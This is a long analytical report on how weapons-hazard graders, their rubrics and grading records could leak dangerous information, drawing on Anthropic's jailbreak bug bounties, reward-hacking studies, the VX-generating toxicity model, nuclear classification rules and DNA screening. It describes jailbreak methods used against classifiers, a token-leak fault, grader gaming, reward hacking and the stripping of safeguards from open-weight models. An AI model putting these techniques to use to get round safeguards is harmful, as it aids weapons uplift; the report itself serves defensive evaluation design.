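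Whether a pass is worth acting on also depends on how much is lost if it is wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct accepted solution a value of 1 and a wrong one a penalty between 0 and 8. When the penalty was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. By the same reasoning, a pass in the table is worth acting on only if its odds of being right exceed the ratio of the loss from a wrong answer to the gain from a right one. Those odds are about 0.09, 0.47 and 4.7, so at a ratio of 4 only the best grader's pass would justify a try. Someone set on mass harm may value success so highly that the ratio is far lower.

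### How much each kind of verdict reveals

So far the grader has returned only a yes or no. A lock with ten dials, each with four positions, has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

If the lock only opens or stays shut, each failure rules out a single combination, and opening it could take all 1,048,576 tries.

If the lock also shows how many dials are correct, 31 tries are enough, and cleverer methods need fewer. The person sets the dials at random, notes the count, and then turns one dial at a time through its other three positions, keeping the position that gives the highest count. That takes one try to start and at most three for each of the ten dials.

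If the lock marks each dial right or wrong, four tries are enough to open it. The person sets every dial to its first position, then to its second, then to its third. Any dial not yet marked right must belong in its fourth position, so the fourth try opens the lock.

The differences come from how much information each reply carries. Finding the combination takes 20 bits, as much information as 20 yes-or-no answers that each halve the possibilities. A pass-or-fail reply carries one bit only if half the candidates would pass. When one in a million would, failure is almost certain, so the reply carries about 0.00002 bits on average. For a random first try, the count carries about two and a half bits and the separate marks about eight.

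These figures assume that the person starts from nothing, which makes the pass-or-fail lock look more secure than it is. If nine of the ten dials are already right and the person doesn't know which one is wrong, only 30 combinations are left to try, three for each dial. With two dials wrong there are 405, and with three there are 3,240. A pass or fail alone therefore gives a novice almost no help, but it could be enough for someone whose plan has a single flaw.

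Real protocols are harder to search than locks. Their steps interact, so correcting one can spoil another. Quantities can take any value, and the searcher isn't told which variables matter. Graders, unlike the locks, can also make mistakes. If the errors are random, the person can submit the same answer several times and average the scores, but that won't remove an error the grader makes every time. However, a written critique can give away more than any of the three locks because it may also explain how to fix a faulty step. If a lock gave the correct setting for every wrong dial, the person could open it on the second try.

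### Verdicts as a training signal

Anyone who can retrain a model can also use verdicts to improve the model that writes the candidates. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. After this is repeated over thousands of questions, the model can write better answers without the grader. This training requires only the scores, so verdict-only access could be enough.

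Researchers already train models this way on medical and scientific questions that have no single correct answer. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model with five different judges, and how well it did afterwards varied substantially depending on the judge. One would expect this if the model learns useful information from the scores.

Finer verdicts also help here, though much less than with the lock. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared a judge that marked each rubric point true or false with one that rated each point from 0 to 10. In both cases, software combined the marks into one reward. The ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger of two judges. The training method compares eight answers to the same question,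 and the model learns nothing if all eight get the same reward. The ratings produced fewer ties. The gains were small, and the largest with the stronger judge was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a set of research questions. However, both versions marked every rubric point, so the experiment doesn't show how badly a model would learn from one pass or fail for the whole answer.

Zhang and colleagues also used a judge without any training. They had it pick the best of several answers, guide a revision, or steer an answer as the model wrote it, and all three methods improved the results. A person could do the first two by hand with a hazard grader.

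Training takes far more verdicts than checking a plan does. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran their main medical model through 12,519 prompts five times. Even one answer per prompt would have meant grading more than 62,000 answers, and the method requires several per prompt. A limit on submissions would block training long before it stopped someone from checking a few plans. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite work in which models improved substantially on spurious rewards, so a better score after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the judge.

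### Searching against a flawed grader

The main objection is that someone who keeps the highest-scoring of thousands of candidate answers is selecting partly for quality and partly for whatever the grader overrates. The more candidates they search, the more the grader's errors may determine which answer scores highest.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. They treated one large reward model (a model trained to score answers) as the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then searched for answers that the smaller ones scored highly. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed this curve:

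true gain = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the selection has moved from the model's ordinary answers, α sets the initial gain, and β sets how quickly errors reduce it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β. Larger reward models reached higher peaks. Picking the best of n answers increases d slowly. It is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000, so sixty times as many answers increase d by only about 30%.

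Mahmoud and colleagues found the same trouble with rubric graders. They trained models against one grader and, whenever it gave credit for a rubric point that the model had previously missed, checked whether a panel of three leading models all rejected the credit. With a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, the share of these credits that the panel unanimously rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. In about a third of all the wrong credits in the study, the rubric point required several things and the answer supplied only some of them. A missing element like that could make a weapons protocol fail.

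A flawed grader can still be useful, though. If its errors are random noise around the true quality, and both follow a bell curve, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true advantage of a high-scoring answer is:

true advantage = apparent advantage × (variance of true quality) / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

If the candidates' true quality and the grader's noise vary equally, half of the top candidate's apparent advantage is real. It is still the best choice, though not as good as its score suggests. Searching for higher scores lowers true quality only when the grader's errors are of another kind, such as a consistent weakness that the search ends up exploiting. Even then, quality usually rises before it falls, so the person can stop early.

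Knowing when to stop training is harder. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weak grader, the grader's score peaked at or near the end of training, long after the real quality had stopped improving. They devised a warning sign, based on the trained model's own probabilities, that peaked within 100 training steps of the panel's best score. But calculating it requires showing the model the rubric, which someone who sees only the verdicts would not have.

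A better grader makes fewer errors for the search to find. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the panel rejected 15–21% of the new credits in medicine and 19–28% in science, and neither rate trended upward. The medical model kept improving on an outside benchmark until training ended, whereas the one trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gain after peaking.

That benchmark also uses rubrics, and it may share their blind spots. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in work by Mahmoud and colleagues, a rubric-based grader preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without a rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, largely because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded the presence of particular content. This is a serious problem for anyone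 hoping to extract a working protocol, since a complete protocol with more errors may be worse than a less detailed one.

Searching against a grader's verdicts is also limited by the information the grader has. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a rule for reward models trained on pairs of answers. The achievable gain grows roughly as √min(K, log M), where K measures search effort and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds log M, more searching adds nothing, and this ceiling rises by only about 40% when M goes from a thousand to a million. The rule very closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A hazard grader gets its knowledge from general training and marking material, so there is no M to put in the formula, but the reasoning still applies because searching can't extract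 information that the grader doesn't have.

Using several graders could help someone get round the errors, but less than it would if the graders made independent mistakes, because their mistakes probably overlap. If two graders each had a false-pass rate of 0.1 and their mistakes were independent, an answer that both accepted would have an 81% chance of working, compared with 32% when only one grader is used. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the kinds of error appeared in nearly the same proportions. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, averaging several judges' scores did not beat the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and discarding answers on which the judges disagreed did beat it, but measuring confidence required the judges' internal probabilities, which an ordinary verdict doesn't include.

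The objection is strongest when someone runs a heavy automated search against a weak grader. It is much weaker when a trained person submits a few dozen plausible plans to a strong grader and uses their own judgement on those that pass, because so small a search is unlikely to turn up plans that pass only through the grader's errors.

### A toxicity predictor run in reverse

Researchers in drug discovery have turned a scoring system to the opposite of its usual purpose. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, had software that proposed new molecules, guided by models that predicted how each would behave in the body. The software normally penalised predicted toxicity. For a 2021 conference run by Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, the company's researchers made it reward toxicity instead. In under six hours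 it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity, according to a 2022 paper by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, which Ekins partly reproduces in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*.

The toxicity model was trained only to score molecules. Its scores became dangerous once the researchers connected it to a generator that could produce thousands of candidates and use the scores to guide its search. Because the company owned both parts, it could submit unlimited molecules and get a numerical score for each one. A person who can see only a hazard grader's verdicts might not have that level of access.

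The researchers neither made nor tested any of the molecules, so nobody knows how dangerous they are, which leaves f in the formula unknown. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational drug design, concludes that the case showed how easy it was to redirect the software, not that the particular molecules were toxic. The most extreme scores deserve the most suspicion, because a search through thousands of candidates tends to pick out the predictor's errors.

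von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, adds that toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs, and that no model could reliably judge whether a molecule was practical to produce. He also saw little reason for anyone to want a new nerve agent when the old ones are deadly enough. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, who helped to run the conference series, agree that known agents are an easier route than new designs. Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* were divided. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, pointed out that past weapons programmes had often failed to turn theory into practice. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up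 a weapons effort.

The sceptics have the stronger case about this predictor, which scored one property out of many. Their criticism is less reassuring about a hazard grader, because evaluators want the grader to judge whether a whole procedure would work, including the practical steps that a toxicity score leaves out.

### Why officials may not confirm or deny

Governments restricted people from confirming sensitive information long before AI. American rules on nuclear secrets, in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, apply when someone with access to classified information comes across some of it in a newspaper, in a book or on a website. That person must not confirm or expand on its technical accuracy, because doing so could cause more damage than the publication already has. An unauthorised release doesn't automatically make the information unclassified.

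The formula shows why an official's comment on a public claim can matter. A reader may have found twenty conflicting claims about a weapon, only one of them true. An official who knows the answer is a grader with a false-pass rate close to zero, and can show the reader which published design to believe without revealing a new one. With f at 0.001 and the other numbers as before, the official's confirmation raises the chance that a claim is true from 5% to 98%.

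The Department of Energy's guidance to staff, *Classification Bulletin GEN-16, Revision 2* (2014), defines a comment broadly, as any activity that would let an outsider locate the information or confirm that it is classified or accurate. Employees may collect published articles on a subject such as uranium centrifuges, but they must not limit the collection to articles that contain classified information, because the selection would itself be a verdict. They also must not annotate an article to show that a section is accurate. Deliberately verifying such information to an outsider can bring criminal penalties.

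The department also warns employees against using "no comment" selectively. If an official discusses false claims freely and falls silent at true ones, the silence confirms them. The department therefore suggests a standard reply for the whole type of information. *Classified and Public*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes training material that gives "I thought everyone knew that" as an example of what not to say. FAS's *Exceptions to the “No Comment” Rule on Nuclear Weapons* explains that Defense Department officials must similarly refuse to confirm or deny the location of nuclear weapons, even when it seems obvious, but must tell the public if there is an accident within the United States.

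A hazard grader with safeguards could give away information in the same way as the selective official. If its blocking classifier stops accurate answers but lets inaccurate ones through to be marked, a person can infer from a refusal that their answer is probably accurate. Refusals based on an answer's topic, regardless of its accuracy, reveal much less.

The comparison has limits. The secrecy rules rest on officials' judgement about risk, not on any published measurement of the harm done by confirmations. Officials also have authoritative knowledge, while a grader may often be wrong. As graders become more accurate, that difference shrinks and the case for treating their verdicts as disclosures gets stronger.

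### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a programme in which people outside the company try to jailbreak its models. Approved hackers sign a non-disclosure agreement and receive free access to a version of the model that Anthropic monitors. They try to find a jailbreak that produces informative answers to eight harmful biology questions, which the blocking classifiers would normally stop. An automated system judges whether they have succeeded by assessing how informative the answers are. The programme has averaged more than 100 active hackers a month since May 2025.

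According to the March 16 terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the company pays up to $35,000 for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions. (The February report gives a maximum of $45,000.) The company pays on a sliding scale, using an internal rubric to judge how detailed and accurate the answers are.

A hacker who succeeds has already obtained a harmful answer, which is the main leak, but a verdict could add to it. Anthropic reports that most of the jailbreaks it has found seem to make the model less capable, sometimes substantially. A hacker without training in biology may therefore have an answer that looks expert but is partly wrong, and a verdict on its accuracy would help them find out. Even if the hacker never sees the assessment, the size of the payment roughly indicates how good the answers were.

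How much more hackers learn depends on whether they see a verdict on each attempt or only the final decision, which Anthropic has not published. From one decision on a set of eight answers, they would learn only whether the whole set passed, and the payment would give them a rough idea of how many answers were correct. An immediate score for each question would be much more useful to someone refining an answer. Anthropic's earlier public challenge, in February 2025, gave faster feedback. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, each of which required participants to get an answer from the model. Participants who passed a level knew that their answer had met the standard.

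The fixed set of questions is probably the strongest limit on what the verdicts can give away. Participants may use the free account only to work on those eight questions, and the assessment applies to what the model writes, so they can't simply submit a weapons plan for grading. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, far more than eight questions, but says it isn't sure whether a shorter exchange could also give meaningful help. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) had a similar design, in which a single jailbreak had to get the model to answer ten biology and chemistry questions.

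Monitoring and vetting offer a different kind of protection, because Anthropic can see what participants ask and can reject applicants or withdraw their access. The non-disclosure agreement covers the questions and the jailbreaks, which makes it harder for participants to share what they have learned but doesn't stop them from using it themselves. Vetting matters more for preventing such misuse, since a participant with bad intentions would leave the programme knowing which questions Anthropic considers dangerous and, if paid well, that their answers were good.

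## What rubrics and grading records contain, and graders built to reveal less

Leaked rubrics and grading records could help someone build a weapon even if the grader stayed secure. How much they would help depends on what evaluators write down and keep.

### How Anthropic made its rubrics

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the rubrics that Anthropic used to test its blocking classifiers. They wanted to know whether a jailbreak had drawn out about as much harmful detail as a model without safeguards would have given. To set that standard, they turned a helpful-only model's answers into a rubric for each question:

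1. A helpful-only model answers the harmful question five times.
2. A language model reads each answer and lists its key phrases by topic. An answer usually yields between 8 and 18 topics.
3. A language model compares the five lists, merges entries that do the same job, and drops those that appear in only one or two answers. The remaining entries become the rubric, at one point each.
4. The researchers compare the original answers with the merged rubric to find *a*, the average number of points that an answer without safeguards earns.
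5. A language model marks each jailbroken answer against the rubric, and the answer passes if it earns a large enough fraction of *a*.

In Anthropic's first bug bounty, which set participants ten questions, the pass mark was half the number of rubric points that the helpful-only model's answer covered, rounded up. In later automated tests it was a quarter of that number, rounded up, with a minimum of two points, and another model also had to grade the answer as covering enough. Most helpful-only answers covered about two thirds of the rubric. On a 12-point rubric that is about 8 points, which gives pass marks of 4 and 2.

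The researchers told the model to pick out specific, technical and non-obvious points, including exact measurements where they mattered, and to label each with its purpose in the process. They told it to leave out general knowledge, routine safety advice and anything already in the question. These instructions are good for grading because padding shouldn't earn points. They also reduce a long answer to the parts a beginner would find hardest to work out.

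Merging the lists can make the rubric more reliable than any of the answers behind it. Suppose each of the five answers has an 80% chance of containing a certain correct detail and a 20% chance of containing a certain mistake, independently of the other answers. The correct detail then has a 94% chance of appearing in at least three answers, while the mistake has a 6% chance. A non-expert reading a single answer couldn't tell the two apart, but merging the lists largely separates them.

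Five answers from one model aren't independent, so a mistake the model makes every time will end up in the rubric. For example, Kaunismaa and colleagues' keyword rubric ranked vetted chemistry procedures no higher than a weak model's answers. A rubric also lacks most of the explanation connecting the steps, although the labels restore some of it. It is closer to a specialist's crib sheet than to a full protocol, and its danger depends on the question and the model that wrote the answers.

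A rubric reveals the same information whichever model applies it. In one worked example, an answer in French earns six points out of twelve, and the grader only has to recognise the rubric's phrases in translation. Participants in the bug bounty also found the grading easy to exploit. In the most successful reports, they had mostly reworded a harmful question to look innocent or elicited very long answers that gained points through their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the evaluation, rather than the classifiers, had been the weakest part of the system. Such a grader's verdicts would be a poor guide for a weapon-maker, but a copy of its rubric would be just as informative as if a much better grader had used it.

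Sharma and colleagues described their ten questions as non-infohazardous, meaning that sharing them would not in itself spread dangerous information. That description doesn't necessarily apply to the answers or the rubrics.

### What later versions changed

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the classifiers but kept the basic method of making rubrics. A change in who saw the rubrics matters more for secrecy. In the first bug bounty, participants learned only which of their answers had passed, without scores, and for most of the programme they could retry once. For later campaigns, Anthropic replaced four of its eight questions and gave participants earlier questions with their rubrics. It also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that reached at least 75% of the detail from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues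 found that sharing the rubrics improved the submissions, and list this among their lessons for other developers.

Rubrics are especially useful to someone who has an answer from a jailbroken model. Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks of Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A rubric built from an unimpaired model's answers would show an attacker many of the gaps and errors that such a jailbreak leaves in a weapons-related answer.

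How much Anthropic revealed by sharing the rubrics depends on the questions it chose. If full answers to them would be of little use to an attacker, sharing the rubrics added little risk. A sample rubric for a harmless question would have been even safer. It could have shown participants how much detail Anthropic expected, though not what kind of harmful content it was looking for.

### Reference answers, critiques and logs

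Sharma and colleagues also graded with reference answers. When they used an automated system to attack their classifiers, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the harmful question, a helpful-only model's answer and the answer the attack produced, and asked it to judge whether the attack's answer covered enough of the helpful-only one. Anthropic already sold Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public, so the sensitive part was the helpful-only answer in its prompt. A reference answer keeps the order and reasoning that a rubric mostly loses, but it also keeps the random errors that merging would have removed. Someone who obtained both could use the rubric to check the answer.

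The rubric method produces another sensitive record before marking starts. Some jailbreaks make a model reply in cipher, so a language model first rewrites the reply in plain English, instructed to preserve its substance and not to simplify technical terms. The evaluator then has a plain-English copy of a reply that the attacker may have received in cipher.

A written critique is most dangerous when it is stored with the answer it criticises, because the two together may amount to a corrected answer. Experts in Kaunismaa and colleagues' study rated most of the judge's reasoning about chemical weapons as useful and accurate. Limiting the grader's reply to a pass or fail doesn't remove this risk if the grader reasons in writing first and the software saves the text. The saved text may include the correct step as part of explaining why the answer's step is wrong.

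Readers can also learn from scored attempts. In one test of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave the model eight earlier reports on a harmless RNA-design task, along with their scores, and told it to improve on them. The company uses the test as an early sign of whether models can learn from previous attempts, as people do in trial-and-error design work. Someone who stole an archive of scored weapons answers would have the same kind of material.

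Deleting all the records would be a mistake, though. Menezes and colleagues could trace Claude's unnoticed refusals through eight earlier sets of results only because the project had kept those results. Records can also help investigators. An open letter published by GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, argues that companies should keep records of DNA orders so that investigators can trace a threat to its source even when no single order looked suspicious, and that knowing about the records deters misuse. The same reasoning applies to graders, because someone could submit a weapons plan one piece at a time.

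Under the terms of its current bug bounty, Anthropic may use, store, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely. For weapons-related material, a permission that broad needs a stricter rule about what staff actually keep. A reasonable rule would treat records according to their use:

| Record | Why an evaluator needs it | Reasonable handling |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, dates and model versions | Comparing models and auditing results | Keep for years and publish totals |
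| Rubrics and reference answers | Repeating the test on the next model | Encrypt while the test is in use, and show only to people who validate it |
| The tested model's answers | Checking the grader against experts | Keep a protected sample and delete the rest |
| Answers that outsiders submit, with their names | Tracing misuse | Encrypt for a fixed period |
| Decoded copies, critiques and reasoning logs | Finding grading errors | Delete after checking |

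### How DNA screening protects its lists

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. To refuse dangerous orders, they need to know which sequences are dangerous, but an attacker could use a good list of those sequences to learn what to make and what to disguise.

One solution is to limit what the list contains. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Wheeler, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes a free screening program called the Common Mechanism. Its first list of dangerous sequences draws only on public databases and covers only pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate. The list adds little to public knowledge, so its developers planned to release it with the code for anyone to inspect. Such a narrow list captures only a fraction of the sequences that someone could misuse. People can also study the open program to look for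 ways around it, although it recognises many variants of the listed sequences. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that later lists containing more novel sequences may have to go only to approved users.

SecureDNA, which Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) describe in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, keeps its list secret even from the people who run it. The system cuts both the list and each order into short pieces. It scrambles each piece with a keyed hash, a one-way calculation that always gives the same result for the same piece, and then looks for matching results. An ordinary hash would not be enough, because someone could scramble every possible short sequence and see which ones were on the list. SecureDNA therefore divides the secret key among several servers, requires a minimum number of them to take part in each calculation, and limits how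 fast anyone can submit pieces. The DNA maker receives an acceptance, an alert or a denial, and the system shows which pieces matched if the hazard is already public. (*Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) found weaknesses in the design, so even a system built by leading cryptographers benefits from outside checks.)

Hashing suits DNA screening because the screening relies on exact matches. A rubric grader has to recognise the same point in different words, so it must read the rubric itself. Hashing wouldn't protect even a single-number rubric point, since someone could hash every plausible value until one matched. SecureDNA's other protections would carry over better. An evaluator could limit submissions, divide control of the rubric between organisations, and explain a lost mark only when the missing point is already public.

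Some rubrics avoid revealing answers by setting out general rules instead. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* describes a rubric for deciding which DNA sequences a company should flag. Its developers ran four screening systems on 1.1 million test sequences, found that the systems agreed on more than 80% of them, and refined the rules in a review with stakeholders. An attacker learns very little from a rule that a company should flag controlled toxins. A rubric for marking a weapons protocol can't be that general, because it has to separate right answers from wrong ones.

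Sometimes a research finding is the sensitive information. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) examines AI tools that redesign proteins. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains that such tools could produce altered versions of dangerous proteins, including toxins, that DNA companies' screening systems failed to catch. The researchers worked on the problem confidentially for two years from late 2023. Publishing everything would have let other scientists check the result, but also helped attackers repeat it.

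According to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT, the journal *Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it left out so much detail that no one could reproduce the work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and one of the researchers, endowed a nonprofit group to set different levels of access and decide how much each applicant could see. *Science* had never used such a system before.

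Tiered release would suit rubrics too. An evaluator could publish its grading method and how often the grader agreed with experts, while showing the rubric only to vetted reviewers. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers for biological software and points out that managed access also gives a basis for overseeing how people use a tool. But somebody has to vet applicants, and pay for the vetting, for as long as the material stays dangerous, and anyone refused access has to take the results on trust.

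### Designs that leave less to steal

Replacing a hazardous task with a harmless one removes most of the danger. Anthropic tested Opus 5 on two such tasks from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with scores for an undisclosed property and has to design new sequences that score higher. In the second, it predicts which of 1,000 altered virus shells will assemble correctly. The virus doesn't cause disease, and gene therapists use it to carry DNA into cells.

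A leaked answer key would spoil these tests, but it wouldn't be a set of weapons instructions. The drawback is that the results are weaker evidence about weapons. Anthropic calls the tasks "necessary but insufficient" indicators of a model's ability to design novel biological sequences. Failure is therefore reassuring, but a model that succeeds may or may not be able to do the dangerous version.

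An evaluator can also keep the answer key where the people and models under test can't reach it. For the virus-shell task, Dyno's system accepted predictions only once per attempt, so the model could not use the results to improve its predictions. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset for assessing baseline nucleic acid sequence* describes a similar approach to testing DNA screening tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent blinded test sequences to the tools' developers and compared the tools' results with its own classifications. Every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and was more than 97% accurate overall.

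A script can score predictions like these. For free text, an evaluator could use a small model that has little hazardous knowledge and give it the rubric only during grading. Anyone who stole the model alone would gain little. But a malicious answer could instruct the grader to repeat its rubric. Sharma and colleagues' prompt includes a warning about attempts to manipulate the grader, but software that passes on only the grader's numerical score would be a stronger defence. The main drawback of using a small model is lower accuracy, particularly on answers from the strongest models.

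Reporting only totals takes almost no effort. Marks for each rubric point reveal the most, as the lock example showed, whereas an average over 100 questions reveals almost nothing about any one answer. But totals also hide faults in the grading. The stray dollar signs that lost some models marks in Beam's tests would have been hard to spot from an average. An evaluator who publishes only totals therefore still needs someone to inspect the individual marks in private, and those marks need protection too.

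If the test needs a knowledgeable grader and a full rubric, the evaluator can keep the model, rubric and answers on isolated machines and release only the scores. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that a US national security memorandum had called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. In such a setting, only people with clearance can check for grading mistakes, and the developer has to arrange for its model to run there.

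Ordinary software errors can also break isolation. In Anthropic's first bug bounty, a fault let participants receive up to 128 tokens (short pieces of text) after the classifier had flagged the output. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on this fault.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, tried writing criteria that contained no secrets. Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff prepared the list at a classification level that let them share it.

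Anthropic built a classifier from the list and generated synthetic prompts to test it, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear*. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels, and Anthropic made corrections. This let the agency use its secret knowledge to improve the classifier without sharing it.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 3.8/5.2 of the test prompts, or roughly three quarters, must have been harmful. A set of about 300 would then contain around 80 harmless prompts, which is too few to establish a very low rate of false alarms. With no errors in 80, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 4%, which would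 be a serious problem in ordinary use, where almost all conversations are harmless.

Anthropic found false alarms when it ran the classifier on a share of real conversations. It flagged some people who were only discussing events in the Middle East. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these conversations as being about the news. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't known it was running.

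The indicators work because their task is easier than a rubric's. They can help show that a conversation is about building a weapon, but not that the design in it would work. A hazard grader built on them could pick out answers for an expert to read, but the expert would still have to judge whether the design would work.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) makes a similar trade when assessing attack plans that people draft with a model's help. One test checks for instructional words such as "steps" alongside technical ones such as "gram", plus references to particular agents. A model crosses this test's threshold if more than 70% of the plans contain at least one piece of interactive technical instruction from the model. In a separate test, experts rate the plans on a four-point scale, and the model crosses the threshold if at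 least 10% of sampled conversations reach expert level.

A leaked copy of these criteria would reveal much less than a detailed answer key, because most of the specialist knowledge stays in the experts' heads. The experts therefore have to spend time grading. The word lists can't replace them, since wrong instructions use the same vocabulary as right ones.

### Removing the knowledge from the model

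Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the nuclear classifier achieves much. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. Her objection is strong for classified facts but weaker for public information that a model could gather and explain. By the same reasoning, a model that never learned the secrets can't reliably judge whether an answer gets them right.

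A developer can create that situation deliberately by leaving hazardous material out of training. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of that model's relative weakness on biological and cyber threats to the avoidance of relevant training. If the gap is real, it offers protection even when refusals don't, because someone who removed the model's refusals or stole its helpful-only version would get less capable help.

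The developer would also lose its most convenient hazard grader, since every version of the model would start with the same gap in its knowledge. It would still need a competent grader, if only to confirm that leaving out the material had worked. A model with this gap may confidently write a protocol that would fail, and a grader with the same gap may mark it as workable. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the model was still dangerous.

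Each replacement has a drawback. Using another company's model means sending that company hazardous answers. Hiring experts to write rubrics for a small grader puts some of the missing knowledge into a file that is much easier to copy than a large model. Training a separate grader on the withheld material would create a model that needs at least as much protection as a helpful-only one. Further training can restore some missing knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and other researchers later improved its predictions about such viruses by training it on them.

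Filtering out most of the material, but not all of it, might leave a model that writes poor answers but still recognises good ones. Such a model could look safe on tests of what it can write while still being useful as a grader, to its developer or to an attacker. The models in Davidson and colleagues' experiments could verify some facts that they couldn't state, but nobody has shown that the same is true of whole protocols.

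## What a grader adds to the help already available

A hazard grader makes a weapon more likely only if it gives someone better help than they already have. As of late 2026, that existing help includes thousands of downloadable models that rarely refuse.

### Defining marginal uplift

Let A stand for everything a person can already use, including textbooks, search engines, public chatbots and any model they can download. The marginal uplift of a grader is then:

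marginal uplift = chance of success with A and the grader − chance of success with A alone

Suppose someone with a search engine has a 1% chance of making and using a weapon that causes mass harm. Adding a downloaded model without refusals raises the chance to 3%, and adding a grader as well raises it to 3.5%. The two models together have added 2.5 percentage points, but the grader's marginal uplift is half a point. A baseline of 2023 tools, like the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6, would give a figure closer to 2.5 points. That figure is useful for judging how much danger AI has added overall, but it doesn't isolate what one grader adds.

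How much a grader adds to the help already available differs from person to person, changes over time, and depends on more than knowledge. The RAND podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) describes uplift as lowering the technical, operational or motivational barriers to acquiring a biological weapon. A passing grade might lower the motivational barrier by persuading a hesitant person that their plan is sound, even if it isn't.

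### Models that anyone can download

A grader arguably adds little, because anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its refusals or find a copy with them already removed, and question it on a computer that nobody monitors. They can also prompt it to grade their plans. A helpful-only model inside a laboratory adds only what it does better than the downloaded one, and an attacker would have to get past the laboratory's controls to use it.

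Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, said in an October 2026 interview that her team had evaluated several open-weight models and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She described the models' capabilities as quite comparable to those of frontier models, the most advanced available. The interview includes no scores, so it is hard to tell how close they are.

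Other tests support the same conclusion. According to the University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026), researchers there and at FAR.AI, an AI security non-profit, defeated the safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tried. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that Financial Times journalists removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The creator of the software they used said people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these had been downloaded 13 million times.

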